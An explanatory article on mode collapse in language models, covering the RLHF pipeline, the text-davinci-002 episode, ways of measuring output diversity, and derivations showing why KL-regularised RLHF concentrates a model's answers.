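# Alternatives to RLHF for training helpful language models without mode collapse

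## How language models are made helpful, and what mode collapse is

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting text. Prediction alone does not make it a good assistant, so developers train it further to follow instructions. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. RLHF makes models more helpful, but it also tends to make a model's answers to the same question more alike, which researchers call mode collapse. Developers can instead train a model to imitate good examples, train it on people's preferences without reinforcement learning, filter its training text by preference scores, or change the training goal to favour a range of good answers. Several of these methods also reduce variety, and the training data can matter as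 much as the method.

### What a base model does

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Post-training is all later training that shapes how the model answers users.

The base model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model runs again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can give a different text each time, and an early draw can change everything after it. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At 0 the program always takes the most likely token, at 1 it uses the model's own probabilities, and above 1 it flattens them so that unlikely tokens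 come up more often.

Base models handle instructions unreliably because they are trained to continue documents. On the web, a question may be followed by an answer, another question or loosely related text, and the base model gives each of these some probability. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, OpenAI's base model GPT-3 might go on to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. The model has the knowledge to answer but does not reliably use it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes post-training as a way to "unlock" abilities GPT-3 already had, using less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training.

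### The RLHF pipeline, with one prompt

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard account of RLHF for following instructions. It describes how the team turned GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT. Leike's Moon prompt can illustrate the steps, with made-up answers and scores.

Training begins with demonstrations, in which a contractor reads a prompt and writes a good answer, such as a few plain sentences about astronauts who flew to the Moon and walked on it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then adjusts the model to raise the probability of each token in that answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. OpenAI used about 40 contractors and about 13,000 training prompts for this step, and went through the data sixteen times. The model stopped getting better at predicting demonstrations it had not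 seen after a single pass, but human ratings of its answers kept rising, so the team continued training.

Next, the SFT model writes several answers to the Moon prompt. One digresses into the theory of gravity, another is accurate but full of long words, and a third is short and clear. A labeller ranks four to nine such answers. Any two of them form a preference pair, which records the one the labeller preferred, so nine answers yield 36 pairs.

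OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, a version of the language model that reads a prompt x and an answer a and outputs a single score, r(x, a). For a pair in which the labeller preferred a to b, the training loss is −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The gap between two scores therefore determines the odds that a labeller prefers one answer to the other. Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each answer, and a gap of one point means about a 73% chance for the higher-scoring one. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and the reward models predicted their choices with about 72% accuracy. Some of the remaining disagreement is surely carelessness, but some is difference of taste, which a single score per answer can't represent.

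The last step is reinforcement learning. Starting from the SFT model, the model in training gets the Moon prompt, writes an answer, and receives the reward model's score. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then makes high-scoring kinds of answer likelier and low-scoring kinds less likely. No person labels these answers. Pushed far enough, the model would drift towards text that the reward model overrates, so OpenAI subtracted a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a frozen copy of the SFT model, the reference model:

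reward = r(x, y) − beta × log( probability of y under the new model ÷ probability of y under the reference model )

Suppose an answer scores 2.0, has become 150 times as probable as it was under the reference model, and beta is 0.1. The natural logarithm of 150 is about 5, so the penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the net reward is 1.5. The average of the logarithm of this probability ratio over the new model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The reward model scores each answer separately, so an answer gets the same score whether the model's other answers to the prompt are near copies of it or nothing like it.

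The gain in helpfulness was large. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to guide it. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. According to Leike, InstructGPT answered the Moon prompt by saying that people went there, took pictures and sent them back so that everyone could see.

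### What open recipes do now

That pipeline is now one option among several. The most fully documented recipe is for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and intermediate models for every stage. Their main models go through SFT, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

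Like RLHF, DPO starts from preference pairs, but it trains the language model on them directly with a classification loss and needs no separate reward model. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct or a program passes its tests. If a user asks for an account of the Moon landing for a six-year-old in exactly three sentences, a program can count the sentences, but no automatic check exists for whether the child would follow it.

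The institute had used the same order of stages a year earlier. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), DPO raised the 13-billion-parameter model's average over ten benchmarks from 56.6 after SFT to 62.0. Researchers still treat this sequence as standard. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) adapts it to study whether one can tell which texts a model was trained on, and *WildTrace* (2026) reruns the three Olmo 3 stages to study a similar question.

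Most of the 2022 pipeline has since changed. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes how two Olmo 3 models were trained. For Think, which reasons at length before it answers, the demonstrations are about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other language models, whereas OpenAI had paid people to write 13,000. For Instruct, which answers directly, a GPT model judged some of the preference pairs. Neither model's reinforcement learning stage has a KL penalty. A third variety, RL-Zero, skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model. Much of the research on diversity uses open models like these because large commercial developers publish much less about their methods.

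### What counts as mode collapse

The term "mode collapse" comes from image generation. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one neural network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The first network sometimes ends up producing the same few kinds of image. In statistics, a mode is a peak of a distribution. For language models, mode collapse means that a model's answers concentrate on a few similar ones when many good answers exist.

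Whether identical answers are a problem depends on the prompt. Everyone who asks for the capital of France wants the same answer. But if a hundred people explained the Moon landing to a child, some would start with the rocket, and others with the footprints or the long trip home. A model that starts ninety out of a hundred explanations with the same sentence has lost much of that variety. People can detect the loss only by comparing many answers to the same prompt.

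Some similarity is also unavoidable, because answers to the same question share a subject. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues drew fifty answers to open-ended prompts from each of 25 models and picked out the fifty most similar answers to each prompt. Those fifty came from about eight different models on average, which the team took as a sign that models are converging. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object that the study used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline. Against a fairer baseline, much of the similarity is what any set of answers to one prompt would have. Some similarity remains beyond that, and they leave open how much it matters.

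Training can make a model's answers less varied by removing wrong ones, which is harmless but easy to confuse with mode collapse. A fall in total diversity is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the lost answers were correct. Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects by sampling sixteen answers per prompt and measuring how much they varied in meaning, first across all answers and then across only the correct ones. On IFEval, a test of instructions with checkable format rules, narrowing among correct answers accounted for 83% of the lost diversity. The share was 57 to 64% on mathematics, and 38% and under 10% on two programming tests. The lowest figure is somewhat doubtful because it comes from a general measure of text similarity. When the team compared the structure of the code instead, Think's correct programs on that test looked rather uniform.

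"Model collapse" differs from mode collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, define it as a degeneration over generations of models, in which one model's output pollutes the training data of the next, rare cases drop out of the data, and later models end up with a distorted and often much narrower picture of the original. Mode collapse can appear in one round of post-training. The terms sometimes overlap, however. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, counted eight definitions of model collapse in the literature, one of which, the disappearance of whole modes of the real data, is sometimes called "mode collapse". They argue that ordinary practice can avoid the catastrophic scenarios, which often assume that developers discard all real data at each generation, and that the loss of diversity already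 under way deserves more attention. The two phenomena are connected when a developer fine-tunes a model on the answers of a mode-collapsed model, because the new model inherits the narrowness.

### The case of text-davinci-002

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) popularised the term among people who study language models. The post, by a researcher using the name janus who worked at the AI safety company Conjecture at the time, describes text-davinci-002, an instruction-following model from OpenAI. At temperature 1, the model answered "are bugs real?" with nearly the same reply every time, saying that there is no one answer, and it often put more than 99% of the probability on a single next token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the older base model davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

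*Mysteries of mode collapse* also reported that raising the sampling temperature did not restore variety. At 1.4 the output changed little, and at 1.9 it soon became nonsense. When janus edited the middle of a reply by hand, the model often still produced the same final sentence, in one case word for word. The post called such endings attractors.

In the original title, janus attributed mode collapse to RLHF, but later added a correction and an apology at the top after learning that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 that way. OpenAI had mentioned in a January 2022 footnote that the InstructGPT models it was selling used a "similar but slightly different" method. According to its later model index, excerpted in *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model-written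 samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. It trained the successor, text-davinci-003, with a reward model and PPO.

The best-known example of collapse attributed to RLHF therefore came from an SFT model. For *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, published in March 2023, other researchers at Conjecture ran some of the same prompts on text-davinci-003 and found no fixation on 97. Across four prompts, they found no consistent ranking of the base, SFT and RLHF models by entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability. They suggested that the KL penalty might protect RLHF models by keeping them close to the base model. That explanation is uncertain because the penalty in the published pipeline keeps the model close to the SFT model, which may itself have collapsed.

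The replication has other weaknesses, several of them acknowledged in the write-up. It first used the wrong base model for comparison, and it tested only a handful of prompts. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, published just afterwards, also showed less even probabilities after RLHF. In the comments, the writer Gwern Branwen objected that, in his experience, text-davinci-003 wrote much less varied poetry than the other model. He also doubted the measure, because a model can have many plausible choices for each next word and still always reach the same ending. His example, from janus's post, was an OpenAI model that had been overtrained on a reward for positive sentiment and steered whatever it was writing towards a wedding party.

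Neither post can settle what RLHF does, because OpenAI never released the data behind these models, and the highly rated samples used to train text-davinci-002 may have come from models that had already collapsed. The episode still shows that a model can collapse without reinforcement learning in its final training.

### Who loses by it

Mode collapse most obviously hurts writers and people looking for ideas, who are a large group. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues sorted. Yet each of these users may be content with the output they get. On a story-writing test, Karouzos and colleagues estimated that sixteen stories from the base model were equivalent to about 6.9 distinct stories, and sixteen from Think or Instruct to about 2.6, but an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.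 *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on Branwen's website, makes the related point that the improvement is visible immediately, while the loss is visible only across many outputs.

The loss is easier to measure for people who draw many solutions and keep the best or most common one. On school mathematics problems, taking the most common of sixteen answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by 0.4. Much of that gap is because Think had less room to improve. It was already right 93% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model. A comparison of two models with equal accuracy on algebra, about 49%, is fairer. The one with twice the diversity among its correct answers gained 15 points from taking the most common answer, while the other gained 7.

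Mode collapse may do the most harm to users whose views differ from the majority's, but evidence about them is the most limited. OpenAI warned in 2022 that it may be wrong to train a model towards the average labeller's preference when a text affects a minority group most. Karouzos and colleagues found that Think's responses to PRISM, a collection of prompts about contested values, were 78% less diverse than the base model's, but their measures could not show which perspectives were missing.

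## How output diversity is measured

Researchers measure diversity by comparing a set of answers. For per-input diversity, they sample many answers to one prompt, compare them, and average the result over prompts. For across-input diversity, they compare answers to many different prompts, taking one from each. Mode collapse is mainly a loss of per-input diversity. But a model can do well on per-input diversity and badly on across-input diversity, as *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation* (2022) points out. For example, it might have ten ways of opening a story and use the same ten whatever the subject.

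### Counting effective answers

The simplest measure is collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. Suppose a model is asked what time resembles and only ever answers "a river" or "a thief". If it gives each answer half the time, two answers match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If it answers "a river" 90% of the time, they match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Dividing 1 by the collision probability gives the effective number of answers, which is the number of equally common answers that would have the same collision probability. The effective number is 2 for the even split and about 1.2 for the uneven one.

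Longer answers almost never match word for word, so *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) also uses a measure that replaces the collision probability with the average similarity between pairs of answers, scored from 0 to 1.

The Vendi Score (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) is also an effective number. It uses a matrix K of the similarities between every pair of n answers, where identical answers have a similarity of 1. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of K/n, the score is exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), the exponential of their entropy. If answers are identical within each group and completely dissimilar across groups, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the answers. The 90/10 model then scores about 1.38, compared with 1.22 by collision probability, because entropy gives more weight to the rare answer. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*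 (2023) extends the score to a family of measures, some more sensitive to rare items and others to duplicates. Effective numbers from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same formula and similarity measure.

The Vendi Score depends heavily on how similarity is measured. Sixteen answers with sixteen different ideas would score 16 if every pair had similarity 0, but only about 3.9 if every pair had similarity 0.7. Some common ways of comparing text do produce similarities that high, so a score of 2.6 for sixteen stories does not mean that the model can write only two or three plots.

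### Comparing wording, meaning and logic

Older measures compare wording. Distinct-n divides the number of different n-grams (runs of n words or tokens) in a set of answers by the total number of n-grams. Longer texts get lower scores because they reuse common words. Psychologists found the same problem decades earlier when measuring children's vocabulary, as the ratio of different words to total words fell the more a child said.

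Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed a correction called expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD). For single tokens, it divides the number of distinct tokens N by the number one would expect from C random draws out of a vocabulary of size V:

EAD = N ÷ ( V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C] )

Across ten dialogue systems, the correction raised the rank correlation with human ratings of diversity from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset and from 0.62 to 0.65 on another, but it has little effect on small samples. With the paper's 30,522-token vocabulary, the denominator for sixteen 100-token answers is about 1,559, compared with 1,600 in the uncorrected ratio.

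EAD also measures only wording, so a model can score well by paraphrasing one idea. To compare meaning, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. The usual measure, often called SBERT after a family of such models, is the average cosine distance between the embeddings of all pairs of answers. This average changes little once diversity is high. If a model spreads its answers evenly over m completely unrelated ideas, the expected distance between two answers is 1 − 1/m, so going from ten ideas to twenty raises it only from 0.90 to 0.95.

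A third method compares replies using a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, which decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, Stasaski and Hearst (2022) ran such a classifier on every pair of replies in both directions, scored each contradiction 1, each neutral result 0 and each entailment −1, and added up the scores. They tested the measure on sets of replies in which crowdworkers had varied the wording but either kept or changed the meaning. Its correlation with the intended diversity was 0.59, the same as for embedding distance, compared with 0.34 for distinct-n. A version weighted by the classifier's confidence reached 0.62, close to the 0.63 of human raters.

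NLI is also an imperfect measure of diversity, because two unrelated stories may not contradict each other at all, and incoherent answers can contradict each other constantly. On PRISM's prompts about contested values, Karouzos and colleagues found that Think's answers still contradicted one another on balance, but they could not tell whether the contradictions reflected several viewpoints or just inconsistency.

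### Choosing a baseline

A diversity score needs a baseline, and the natural one for isolating the effect of post-training is the base model. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared eight base models (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) with their official instruction-tuned versions on stories beginning "Once upon a time". The instruction-tuned versions were substantially less diverse in meaning, and the larger ones were generally less diverse than the smaller. But some of a base model's variety consists of errors, so when a program can check the answers, researchers may count only the correct ones, as Karouzos and colleagues did.

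For open-ended writing, human writing is the more meaningful comparison. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) collected human stories for 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum and had ten models respond to the same prompts. They left out the Olmo 3 base model because its stories were incoherent. In each comparison, two candidate stories were judged on which had the narrative more similar to that of a reference story for the same prompt. When one candidate came from the same model as the reference, it usually won 80–90% of the time. When the reference and one candidate were both written by people, the human candidate won only 30.8% of the time.

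An automatic method made these choices by comparing embeddings of each story's themes, actions and outcomes. On 100 test cases, it agreed with human annotators 82% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 86%. The direction of the result looks solid, but the percentages depend on which models are compared with the human writers. When a language model judged smaller groups of stories, the human figure was 6.8% against leading commercial models and 50% against small Olmo models. The comparison is also between one model and many writers, and a single person writing the same story twice might repeat a good deal too.

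Human baselines are becoming harder to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot for their critique of *Artificial Hivemind*, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. They also note that people give identical answers to some prompts, such as "as busy as a ___". The aim may then be to match human variety rather than exceed it. Skobelev and colleagues divide a model's collision probability by that of the human population, so that 1 is a match and 2 means half as many effective answers. On opinion surveys, three of four instruction-tuned models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems the four ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some varied more than human programmers. (They also prove that the gap must vanish as a model approaches the human distribution.)

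A model's output can also be compared with its training data, and even models without post-training produce less varied text than they were trained on. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) gave models three to five tokens from their training text, had them write the next two to four, and compared these continuations with the real ones. They used a relative of the Vendi Score that discounts variety in the prompts. The effective number was about 339 for OLMo's training data, 297 for OLMo with ordinary random sampling, and 219 when OLMo always chose the likeliest token. Two older families, Pythia and GPT-Neo, were about 8% below their training data with random sampling. Post-training therefore cannot explain the whole gap between a chatbot's output and human text, although fragments this short are weak evidence about the variety of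 complete answers.

### Why measures disagree

A model's outputs can become less varied in meaning while becoming more varied in wording. On the story-writing test, EAD rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher who used only EAD would have concluded that post-training made the stories more diverse. The measures sometimes agree. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that diversity fell during the earlier OLMo 2's post-training, whether measured by wording, by embeddings or by a new measure of how predictable each answer is from the previous ones.

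In the most detailed comparison of measures, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (November 2026), Qiu, Hu and colleagues applied 25 measures to answers from 18 models and concluded that models "say similar things in different words". For each measure, they scaled the average distance between two models' answers so that 0 means as far apart as random pairs of answers and 1 means as close as two answers from the same model. Pairs of different models scored 0.905 on embeddings but 0.341 on BLEU, which counts shared phrases, and about 0.1 on the formulas they used to open and close their answers.

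They also asked people to rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity. Meaning had the most influence on how similar the raters judged the answers overall, but form, such as length and the use of lists, mattered too. Embedding similarity had a correlation of only 0.42 with the ratings of meaning, compared with 0.61 for matching the two answers sentence by sentence. The correlation between embedding similarity and the ratings of form was 0.14, which is not statistically significant. One reason for these low correlations is that an embedding largely captures the topic, which all answers to a prompt share. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same prompt typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when their ideas were different, compared with about 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts.

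The choice of measure can reverse a trend. Among fifteen open models released from 2024 to 2026, Qiu and colleagues found that the distance between different models' answers fell by 10% when measured with embeddings but rose by 9.6% when measured with sentence-level matching. Answers from the same model grew more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. The models also differed in size and design, so these trends can't be attributed to any one change in training. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), which measures how much models' factual claims vary, found that diversity has generally increased over time.

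### Answer length and temperature

Post-training usually makes answers longer, which can by itself change a diversity score. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) explains that longer texts repeat more n-grams, and that an embedding has to represent more text with the same number of values, which can blur differences in meaning. Both effects make a post-trained model look less diverse than it is. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) warns that conclusions about diversity are unreliable unless they account for length. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) addresses this by ranking each text only against others of the same length. In their Olmo 3 results, Karouzos and colleagues found that length did not explain which models were more diverse.

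Sampling temperature has a more direct effect. At temperature t, the sampling program raises each token's probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to add up to 1 (*Improving Diversity in Language Models*, 2025). If the river and the thief are single tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the split becomes 75/25 at a temperature of 2, or 1.6 effective answers. At 0.6, the split becomes about 97.5/2.5, or 1.05 effective answers. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0.

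Using the same temperature for all models can still mislead, because models respond to temperature differently. When Thennal D K and Hatzel raised it from 0.2 to 1.0, the share of comparisons in which the Olmo SFT model's stories matched each other fell from 99.2% to 76.9%, while the later DPO and reinforcement learning versions hardly changed. An experimenter who tested only at 0.2 could easily conclude that SFT had already caused nearly all the loss of diversity. No single temperature is obviously correct, either. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), low temperatures made models give the same answer to some survey questions every time, while higher ones produced more invalid answers. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) found that going from 0.1 to 1.0 increased diversity under every training method it tested but made answers less concise. Results at several temperatures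 are therefore more informative than results at one.

### Measuring helpfulness and diversity together

Researchers usually score helpfulness one answer at a time. A person or another language model compares two models' answers to a prompt, and a model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Instruction-following tests such as IFEval use automatic checks instead. Like a reward model's scores, these averages cannot show whether a model's answers to the same prompt are nearly identical. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 67 papers introducing benchmarks and found that over 90% evaluated models on a single answer per prompt.

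For problems with checkable answers, pass@k gives some information about output diversity that a single answer can't. It is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent try, it succeeds at least once in k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass@k is the average of this probability over all problems.

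If a model always repeats the same answer to a problem and is right on 60% of problems, it solves 60% however many tries it gets. A model with an independent 40% chance on every try at every problem solves 64% with two tries and 99.97% with sixteen. Two Olmo 3 models show a smaller reversal on HumanEval, a programming test. Think solved 87.7% of the problems on one try and Instruct 81.2%, but with sixteen tries Instruct led by 98.2% to 95.7%.

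To estimate pass@k, researchers draw n answers, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. The estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), uses 256 answers per problem and reports pass@k for several values of k, because training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes pass@1 as a measure of reliability and pass@k as a measure of coverage. Users benefit from coverage only if they have a way to recognise the correct answer.

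Pass@k is an incomplete measure of diversity. If training shifts probability from five correct proofs to one, without changing the total probability of a correct answer, pass@k stays the same. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) therefore argues that a better pass@k does not prove that training preserved diversity.

NoveltyBench combines the two qualities for open-ended requests. It has 1,100 prompts, such as requests for a riddle or a car recommendation, and samples ten answers to each at temperature 1. A classifier treats two answers as different only if someone who had read one would probably benefit from the other, so a story with new names but the same plot does not count as different. The classifier matched human labels on 79% of test pairs. The benchmark reports the number of distinct answers and a "utility" score, in which a reward model rates each answer from 1 to 10, repeats score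 zero, and later answers count for less because a user may have stopped reading. If all ten answers are rated 8, the utility is 8 when they are all distinct and about 1.8 when they are all equivalent.

GPT-4o, a leading model when the benchmark appeared in 2025, gave an average of 2.9 distinct answers out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. The researchers also wrote eight answers to each of 100 prompts, and these were more diverse than most models' output, even though the writers all worked or studied at one university. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, gave the most distinct answers, 6.7, but its utility was only 2.8, below GPT-4o's 3.3. Gemma 2 2B had the highest utility of the twenty models, 4.6, and gave 5.7 distinct answers.

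## Why RLHF narrows a model's outputs

RLHF narrows a model's outputs partly because of its training objective and partly because of its preference data. The objective turns small differences in reward into very large differences in probability. The data may also favour conventional text, and the objective then amplifies that bias. The objective is easier to analyse because there is an exact formula for the distribution that RLHF would produce if training optimised it perfectly.

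### The target distribution

Take a single prompt. Let p(y) be the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and ref(y) the probability under the reference model. RLHF looks for the p that maximises the average reward minus beta times the KL divergence:

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − beta × Σ p(y) log( p(y) ÷ ref(y) )

The sums run over every possible answer. Now define another distribution,

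target(y) = ref(y) × exp( r(y) ÷ beta ) ÷ Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for r(y) and substituting the result into J leaves

J(p) = beta × log Z − beta × KL(p, target)

Z does not depend on p. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when p equals the target.

Suppose the reference model starts its explanation of the Moon landing with the rocket 40% of the time, the footprints 35% and the trip home 25%. For simplicity, treat each opening as one answer, with rewards of 2.0, 1.8 and 1.7. These rewards are nearly tied, since a gap of 0.2 means labellers would choose the better answer only 55% of the time. With beta at 0.1, the target distribution is 87% rocket, 10% footprints and 3% trip home. The effective number of answers, calculated from collision probability,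 falls from 2.9 to 1.3. With beta at 1, the split would be much closer to the original, at 46%, 33% and 21%.

Dividing the target probability of answer a by that of answer b cancels Z:

target(a) ÷ target(b) = [ ref(a) ÷ ref(b) ] × exp( (r(a) − r(b)) ÷ beta )

With beta at 0.1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds by exp(10), or about 22,000. Yet a gap of 1 means only that about 73% of labellers prefer a. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, consider a beta of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used. There, a gap of just 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10^43. (Beta matters only relative to the scale of the rewards, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta.)

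The KL penalty gives some protection. It is equivalent to a bonus for entropy, which favours varied answers, plus a bonus for answers that are likely under the reference model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives some probability to every answer the reference model could produce, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof rules out only total collapse, because an answer with a probability of one in a million is still possible but users will practically never see it.

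### When raters disagree

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, analyse RLHF as if it were a voting system. Suppose that a share q of raters prefers answer a to answer b. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rule linking score gaps to preferences that reward models normally assume, the gap is log(q ÷ (1 − q)), and the odds formula becomes

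target(a) ÷ target(b) = [ ref(a) ÷ ref(b) ] × ( q ÷ (1 − q) )^(1/beta)

If 80% of raters prefer one answer to another, the odds in its favor are 4 to 1. With beta at 0.1 and equal probabilities under the reference model, the target odds are 4^10 to 1, about a million to one, so the ideal model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. On that view, a beta of 0.1 amounts to counting the raters' evidence ten times.

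Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of beta at 0.01 to 0.1. The formula gives these probabilities for the majority's answer when the reference model finds both answers equally likely:

| Raters who prefer the answer | Beta = 1 | Beta = 0.1 | Beta = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

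These figures assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds, that the reward model has learned the raters' split exactly, and that training reaches the optimum, none of which is perfectly true in practice. They also assume equal reference probabilities, but in the 80/20 case the majority's answer still dominates when those probabilities differ greatly. If the minority's answer were 1,000 times as likely as the majority's under the reference model, the majority's would still be about 1,000 times as likely under the target.

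Without a KL penalty, the optimum under RLHF is to give the majority's preferred answer every time, however small the majority. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example of a 51/49 split in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They call the near-total loss of minority preferences "preference collapse" and stress that it can happen even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly, so a more accurate reward model would not prevent it.

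The same amplification applies to style and problem-solving. Slocum and colleagues argue that RLHF would choose one of two synonyms nearly every time, even when people have no strong preference between them. This requires at least a slight lean, because an exact tie leaves the reference odds unchanged, but at a beta of 0.1, a 55/45 lean produces 88% use of one word. Slocum and colleagues also imagine a geometry problem that can only be solved with coordinates, although 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. A model that matched those shares would almost certainly try coordinates at least once in sixteen attempts. At the same beta, the target uses coordinates less than 2% of the time and has about a 24% chance of trying them at least once in sixteen attempts.

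### Why rare good answers stay rare

If two answers have the same reward, the exponential term in the odds formula is 1, so their odds under the target are the same as in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this is normal with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer gets 1 and every wrong one gets 0.

Suppose the reference model gives a common correct solution 30% of the time and an unusual correct one 2% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. With beta at 0.1, the target gives the common solution about 94% of the time and the unusual one about 6%. Errors almost vanish and the unusual solution becomes three times as frequent, but it is still fifteen times rarer than the common one, and lowering beta further does not change that ratio. The target has the same imbalance between correct answers as the reference model, so strictly it has not lost variety among them,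 but the imbalance may be severe if supervised fine-tuning has already narrowed the model.

When the rarer answer also has the higher reward, beta determines which of the two dominates. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a likely answer had a reward of 0.75 and one about seven times rarer had a reward of 1. The formula predicts equal probabilities at a beta of about 0.13. The likely answer should dominate above that value and the higher-reward one below it, and they found this when they trained at 0.15 and 0.10. Tuning beta can therefore balance one pair of answers, but a different pair will generally need a different value.

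### Reversing the KL penalty

KL divergence is not symmetric, so researchers have tried using it in the other direction. The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages log(p ÷ ref) over the new model's answers. Forward KL averages log(ref ÷ p) over the reference model's answers, so it becomes large when the new model almost never produces answers that the reference model often produces. Forward KL is therefore generally thought to cover all the peaks of a distribution, and reverse KL to concentrate on one.

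GX-Chen and colleagues explain that this reputation comes from problems in which a simple curve has to approximate a complicated one. A single bell curve can't match two separate peaks, so it must either fit one or spread across both. A language model is flexible enough to match both peaks under either divergence, so whether it learns two peaks depends on whether the target has them.

With a forward KL penalty, the target is

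target(y) = beta × ref(y) ÷ ( L − r(y) )

where L is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with equal rewards have equal denominators, so they again keep their reference odds. For unequal rewards, this target is gentler than the usual one but still narrows as beta falls. In the Moon example, a beta of 0.1 gives a split of 79/14/7, compared with 87/10/3 under reverse KL. At 0.01, the rocket opening has more than 97%.

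### The objective and the optimiser

Collapse can result from the objective itself, even without training flaws such as too little exploration or a crude algorithm. In the rewritten objective, J equals a constant minus beta times the distance from the target, so any change that improves J also moves the model closer to the target. If the target gives one answer 99.9999% of the time, a model that still offers alternatives hasn't finished training, and more computing power or a better algorithm would make it narrower. GX-Chen and colleagues describe the loss of diversity as built into the objective, whichever algorithm optimises it.

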